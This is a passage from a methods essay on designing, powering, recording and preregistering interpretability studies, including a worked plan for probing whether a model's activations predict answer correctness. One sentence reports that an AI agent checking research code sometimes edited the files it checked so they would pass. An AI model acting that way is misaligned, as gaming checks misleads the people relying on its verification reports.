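where μ is the overall average, D_r the effect of the dataset and M_m the effect of the method. I_rm is the interaction, meaning how unusually well or badly this method does on this dataset, together with any remaining noise.

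Suppose the researcher runs 12 specifications on 20 datasets, or 240 runs. A standard analysis of variance produces three mean squares, with these expected values:

- datasets: σ_I² + 12σ_D²
- methods: σ_I² + 20σ_M²
- interaction: σ_I²

If the mean squares are 110, 322 and 2 squared percentage points, then σ_D² = (110 − 2)/12 = 9, σ_M² = (322 − 2)/20 = 16 and σ_I² = 2. The standard deviation is 3 points between datasets and 4 between methods. Making every dataset four times as large would reduce σ_D² to about 2.25 and σ_I² to about 0.5, but leave σ_M² at 16. The total variance would fall only from 27 to about 19, so this researcher should look at the methods. If σ_D² were 16 and σ_M² were 9, the larger datasets would halve the total, from 27 to 13.5.

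Each dataset should use different base questions for both training and testing. Bootstrap samples are easier to obtain, but they all come from one original dataset, so its peculiarities favour the same methods every time. This inflates the estimated variance between methods by roughly σ_I², an amount the researcher can subtract. Running several seeds in each cell separates training noise from the interaction.

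Circuits need a different calculation because the Jaccard index compares two circuits at a time. The researcher can average it over pairs with the same method and different data, and again over pairs with the same data and different methods. The lower average identifies the larger source of disagreement. With 20 datasets and the seven configurations of Méloux and colleagues, this takes 140 searches per model and task, not many more than the 100 they ran for the bootstrap alone. Testing each circuit on the other datasets, with only its selected edges in place, would then show whether the circuits also differ in what they compute.

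## A worked study plan, from question to reported claim

The researcher in the running example wants to report that a language model's activations predict whether its next answer will be correct, and to identify the layers where they do. These are the decisions to write down before anyone sees a test score.

| Decision | Running example |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Accuracy, on new general-knowledge questions, of a logistic regression probe trained on 600 questions |
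| Smallest effect of interest | 60% accuracy (chance is 50%), and a lead of 6 points over a text-only classifier |
| Unit of analysis | Base question, in three wordings |
| Family of tests | 32 layers × 3 extraction methods = 96 |
| Null models | Text-only classifier; 100 copies of the network with random blocks and the trained word vectors |
| Pilot | 40 questions in 10 wordings, which the main study does not reuse |
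| Sample size | 1,000 base questions: 600 for training, 140 for validation, 260 for the test |
| Confirmatory specification | The combination of layer and extraction method with the highest validation score |
| Sensitivity grid | 18 specifications at that layer |
| Stopping rule | Open the test set once and never add questions to it |

The confirmatory specification first has to beat both chance and the text-only classifier, each at the 5% level. These two tests need no correction, because the specification has to pass both and the researcher has already chosen it using the validation questions. If it fails either test, the researcher makes no claim about any layer. Otherwise, they run the maximum-statistic test on all 96 combinations to find out which other layers carry the information. This fixed order keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

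The grid combines the three extraction methods with three ways of fitting the probe (the planned regularisation, much stronger regularisation, or a difference of means) and two ways of balancing the classes (dropping surplus cases or weighting them). It doesn't vary the treatment of "I don't know" answers, because excluding them would change which questions the accuracy describes. The researcher counts these answers as incorrect and reports the result of excluding them separately.

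### How many questions the plan needs

The second step determines the size of the test set. Detecting an accuracy of 60% in one of 96 combinations takes about 422 independent observations after a Bonferroni correction. With ten wordings per question and a correlation of 0.3 between their results, the design effect is 3.7, so the study needs

422 × 3.7 ≈ 1,560 texts, from 156 base questions.

A single test on independent texts would need 153 texts. Correcting for 96 tests multiplies that number by about 2.8, and the clustering of paraphrases within questions multiplies it by a further 3.7. Using more questions with fewer paraphrases of each reduces the total number of texts needed.

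| Wordings per question | Texts needed | Base questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 422 | 422 |
| 2 | 549 | 274 |
| 3 | 675 | 225 |
| 5 | 928 | 186 |
| 10 | 1,561 | 156 |

The cheapest design depends on what a new question costs. If adding a base question costs r times as much as adding a wording, and ρ is the correlation between wordings, the best number of wordings is

m = √(r(1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ = 0.3 and r = 10, the most efficient number is about five wordings per question. Ten would be most efficient only if adding a question took about 43 times the resources of adding a wording. Public trivia collections contain tens of thousands of questions, so here one wording per question would be most efficient. The plan uses three so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrasing.

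The pilot of 40 questions is consistent with ρ between about 0.18 and 0.42. At 0.42, three wordings per question require 776 texts from 259 questions, so the plan uses 260 test questions. That makes 780 texts, half as many as with ten wordings.

If ρ is 0.3, these 780 texts provide about as much information as 490 independent observations. If the probe and the text-only classifier disagree on 30% of texts, and the differences between them also have a correlation of 0.3, this is enough to detect a lead of about 6 points with 80% power. Detecting a 3-point lead would take almost 1,100 test questions. Testing only whether one chosen probe beats chance would take about 82 questions.

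The effect size should not come from the pilot. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) studied whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. For one model, a pilot with 100 items found a difference of 8.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 19.1. For another, the pilot difference of 3.8 points implied that about 1,800 items were needed, but a run with 300 items found a difference of 6.0 points (p = 0.046). Either the pilot underestimated the effect or the larger run overestimated it.

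*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a protocol for comparing models across languages, sets useful limits on a pilot. Researchers may use the pilot to estimate how related the items are and how often two conditions disagree, but not to choose hypotheses, directions or reporting thresholds. If the required sample exceeds their budget, they postpone data collection rather than lower the standard.

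### Simulating the whole pipeline

The formula leaves out several things that affect power. The validation questions may pick a poor layer, and the overlap between layers makes the maximum-statistic test less strict than Bonferroni. The researcher can account for these by extending the simulation that Card and colleagues recommend, so that it runs the complete analysis on artificial data.

The simulation uses the model's activations on about 1,100 spare questions, each in three wordings. It assigns the labels at random, so nobody has to check the model's answers. It then plants an effect by moving the activations of the questions labeled "correct" along one direction in some of the layers.

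If the activations are roughly normal and the chosen direction is uncorrelated with the others, the best possible probe for a shift of δ standard deviations has an accuracy of Φ(δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 60% therefore requires a shift of about 0.51 standard deviations. A probe trained on 600 questions will do worse than the best possible probe, so the researcher increases the shift until trained probes average 60%.

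```
split the spare questions into training, validation and test pools
sizes = 150, 200, 260, 320          # numbers of test questions

for effect in (none, planted):
    repeat 200 times:
        resample questions within each pool, keeping wordings together
        give each question one random label, shared by its wordings
        if effect is planted:
            shift the "correct" questions in layers 14 to 22
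        fit all 96 probes on the training questions
        chosen = probe with the highest validation score
        for n in sizes:
            score all 96 probes on the first n test questions
            store all scores, their maximum, and the score of chosen

for n in sizes:
    cutoff_1  = level that 5% of chosen scores exceed, effect none
    cutoff_96 = level that 5% of maxima exceed, effect none
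    power_1   = share of planted runs with chosen above cutoff_1
    power_96  = average share of planted combinations above cutoff_96
```

Splitting the questions before resampling keeps copies of the same question from ending up in both the training and test sets. The same fitted probes can be used for every test size, so the simulation takes 400 × 96 = 38,400 fits, or about 11 hours at one second each. With 200 runs, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about 6 percentage points. The simulation covers only the comparison with chance, so the researcher still needs the formula for the lead over the text-only classifier.

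The researcher can also use the simulation to choose a metric. *Towards a power analysis for PLS-based methods* (2024) simulated pilot data for a linear classifier and compared three tests. With ten samples and the largest effect, a test based only on the predicted classes had average power of 26%, while two tests that used the classifier's continuous output had 51% and 69%. Like the first test, accuracy ignores how far each score lies from the threshold, so the AUROC may need fewer questions. The difference in power is probably much smaller with hundreds of questions.

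A simulation can miss a problem that its artificial data do not contain. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) tests whether models of living cells capture the effects of programmed light. In checks on artificial data before the main study, all 16 tests without an effect passed, and the average of four models had 100% power at a signal strength of 10%. But the method failed when the model was slightly wrong and the analysis pooled many cells that had received the same light program. The simulations missed this because the power pilot had only one artificial response per light program instead of hundreds, and the final rehearsal used data that were too simple. In the running example, the same mistake would be to simulate 780 unrelated texts instead of 260 questions, each in three wordings.

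### A record for each claim

After collecting the results, the researcher fills in one spreadsheet row for each sentence in the abstract that reports a finding. The example row below is displayed vertically and uses invented numbers.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the model's coming answer will be correct is linearly decodable from its last-token activations at layers 15 to 24 |
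| Estimand | Accuracy on new general-knowledge questions of a probe trained on 600 questions |
| Specification | Logistic regression, last token, raw activations; layer 20 chosen on validation questions |
| Data split | Test set: 260 base questions in 3 wordings, opened once |
| Number of tests | 96 |
| Estimate and interval | Layer 20: 64% (95% interval 60% to 68%) |
| Corrected p-value | Between 0.001 and 0.03 for the ten layers |
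| Range over the grid | 58% to 66% in 18 specifications |
| Null result | Text-only classifier 57%, a lead of 7 points (2 to 12); best of 100 random networks 58% |
| Alternatives not ruled out | A stronger text classifier might match the probe |
| Applies to | This network and general-knowledge questions in English |
| Code version | Commit 3f9a2c1 |

The smallest p-value, 0.001, is the lowest possible with 999 shuffles. If a field is empty, the researcher has to run the missing analysis or weaken the sentence.

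The fields for alternatives and scope come from a checklist in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026). *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes systems that trace each claim to the experiments, assumptions and other claims it depends on. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. A record like this one would have made the differences in method easier to see, although it could not have resolved the disagreement.

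### Permitted wording

The researcher also drafts the possible conclusions in advance, together with the rule for choosing between them. The numbers here are invented too.

| Outcome | Rule | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The first step passes and all 18 specifications score at least 55% | "Whether the coming answer will be correct is linearly decodable at layer 20 (64%, against 57% for a text-only classifier). All 18 planned analyses scored at least 58%." |
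| Dependent on one choice | The first step passes, but specifications that share one option score below 55% | "Correctness is decodable at layer 20 from the last token (64%). Probes on the mean over tokens scored only 51% to 54%." |
| Inconclusive | The first step fails, and the interval for the lead over the text includes both 0 and 6 points | "The probe scored 59% and a text-only classifier 57%. The difference of 2 points (−3 to 7) does not show whether the activations add anything to the wording." |

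The 55% limit allows for sampling error, since a specification with a true accuracy of 60% would score below 55% on this test set only about 1% of the time. If the low scores share no single option, the researcher should name the failing combinations in the sentence. If the interval for the lead lies entirely below 6 points, the researcher can say that any advantage over the text is smaller than the study set out to find.

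These sentences don't include the claim that layer 20 "encodes" or "represents" correctness, or that the model uses the information. Even a successful intervention may support a weaker claim than it seems to. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found features in the small language model GPT-2 that responded selectively to particular names. Removing such a feature had a causal effect: it weakened the model's preference for the right name. But after he removed fifteen at once, the model still answered correctly on 98% of test prompts. He could therefore claim that the features influence the answer, but not that they are necessary for it.

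### How often wording exceeds the evidence

In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues published an audit of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They sorted each claim's wording and the method behind it into three levels. The lowest is association, such as a probe's accuracy. The next is the effect of an intervention, such as switching off a component. The highest covers what would have happened in a particular case, and claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique. The wording was at a higher level than the method in 53.5% of claims (95% interval 44% to 63%), and two levels higher in 12.4%, as when researchers report a probe's score and write that the model "encodes" the property.

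The exact share depends heavily on the coder and the method. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the first classification with human oversight. When seven models classified the same claims with fixed instructions, the share ranged from 34% to 66%, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42%. Joshi and colleagues also coded hedged claims, such as "may encode", as unhedged. Excluding gaps that rest only on conventional phrases lowers the original share from 53.5% to 47.0%.

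The word "encodes" is ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues' codebook puts it at the highest level, but their checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association, and many researchers use it to mean only "is decodable from". Joshi and colleagues warn against taking the audit as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. It is better evidence that readers can't tell from the verb how strong a claim is. Writing "is linearly decodable from" avoids the ambiguity.

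Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, read ten papers to see whether they stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, so the result can't be used to estimate how common the omission is. They also report that none of 30 papers in a second audit had such a section, but the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the full papers had one.

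### Checking claims by running the code

A claim record is useful only if the code produces the numbers in it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that checks interpretability research by running its code, repeating the experiments and comparing the results with the report. They tested it on 30 projects. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that did not follow from the results.

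AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, so these figures are weak evidence about published research by people. The counting rule also raises them, because a project failed if it missed any checklist item in any of three runs. The individual failures are more informative. One project reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that its code used only the first 20 examples, and the full dataset gave 0.72. Another report stated that its evidence "strongly supports" a proposed circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The most common failure of consistency was a missing test of statistical significance.

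The agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers identified, and 51 that they had missed. Its judgements matched the reviewers' more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% of the time when it could not run the code. The reviewers were three of the authors, and each project had only one reviewer. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass.

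For the running example, a much simpler check helps a lot. A colleague takes the commit in the record, runs the analysis with one command and compares every number in the abstract with the output. Rerunning faulty code reproduces its error, so to catch a probe that reads the wrong token, the colleague would also have to compare the code with the written specification.

### Preregistration

The researcher can preregister the plan by publishing it before collecting any data. Vaccaro notes that preregistered studies in the social sciences tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This may be partly because preregistration reduces flexible analysis, but researchers may also preregister different kinds of study.

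*Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) reports three preregistered studies of networks that process simulated fluid flow. For the second and third, the code would not load the test data unless the registered plan was in place and unchanged. The paper labels every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. The third study's criterion for success was finding a direction in the activations that controls the shape of the flow pattern in at least four of five newly trained networks. Such a direction appeared in three, so the verdict was "partially supported". Without a threshold fixed in advance, three out of five could easily have been reported as a success.

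*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a network's training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. The researchers also trained networks with three more seeds and have not looked at the results, so that they can test later predictions on them. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of the language model Gemma's activations, fixed in advance how large a difference would matter, and reported a result opposite to its registered prediction.

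A preregistered hypothesis can still be too loose to test. Munigety registered that the selective features might be necessary, might contribute, or might have no effect, so almost any result would have fitted one of these options. The plan for the running example avoids this by stating which scores lead to which reported claim.

The date of the plan also needs independent proof. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports the minute at which its researchers froze their plan and gives a digital fingerprint that lets readers check a copy. But the paper acknowledges that only a private repository records the time. A public registry such as OSF or AsPredicted would provide an independent date.

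### When data are easy to regenerate

Even an independent timestamp doesn't prove that the researcher registered the hypothesis before running the experiment. Medical researchers register a trial before the patients' outcomes exist, but a probing study often uses a public model and public questions, so the researcher can see the result before registering the hypothesis.

Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that researchers should preregister because reanalysis is so easy that it tempts them. She compares AI experiments with systematic reviews, which researchers now routinely register even though published studies are easy to reanalyse. Her template asks researchers to confirm that they have not started collecting data, and to disclose how many prompts and models they tried in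 the pilot. A dishonest researcher can lie about both, and publishing the code doesn't solve this because it shows only the analysis that the researcher kept.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register their full procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, then run the test on the first qualifying model that comes out. Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with no real effect, using 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings. Configurations that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. Thomas and colleagues then preregistered their own test, and six of seven false effects disappeared on the next model.

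Chance could explain much of the 72.7%. The model judged which of two days had fewer calories for 100 pairs of days, and a false effect meant choosing the second day at least 53 times. A model guessing at random would do this in about 31% of attempts, so about 69% of false effects would disappear on the next model even if the prompts had no influence. The protocol still works, since a fresh test is supposed to remove lucky results, but the 72.7% is weak evidence that misleading prompts fail to transfer between models.

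To test a claim about one particular network, the researcher can use new questions. A colleague could write the 260 test questions after the registration date, or draw them from a quiz that has not yet taken place. The next suitable open model to be released is a good test of a claim about language models in general. In that case, the plan has to give the layer as a fraction of the network's depth, because the new model may have a different number of layers.

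### Whether exploratory work needs all this

The most common objection to a plan like this is the time and effort it takes. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites a survey in which researchers said that preregistration caused more stress and made projects longer, although they recommended it overall. The computing time is modest by comparison. At one second per fit, the plan takes about 41 hours: 27 for the maximum-statistic test, 11 for the pipeline simulation and almost 3 for the probes on 100 random networks. Modgil's three studies used about 70 hours on one consumer graphics card. Most of the researcher's effort goes into writing the plan and thinking through the possible outcomes.

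For exploratory work, that time would often be wasted. A researcher who does not yet know whether to study correctness or confidence, or which token to read, can't sensibly register a specification. Many of the options in the plan would also be guesses. Vaccaro asks only that researchers label results from this stage as exploratory, not that they preregister. She also allows staged plans, as long as researchers fix the rules for moving between stages beforehand. For example, a researcher could commit to switching to harder questions if the model answers more than 90% of the pilot questions correctly.

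Lan and colleagues want guidelines to set minimal requirements, and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. For exploratory probing, the researcher probably needs only to set aside the test questions on the first day, split by base question, and log every combination tried. Neither step takes more than a few minutes, and skipping either is hard to make up for later. If the exploration turns up something worth claiming, the researcher can write the full plan and still have 260 unused test questions.
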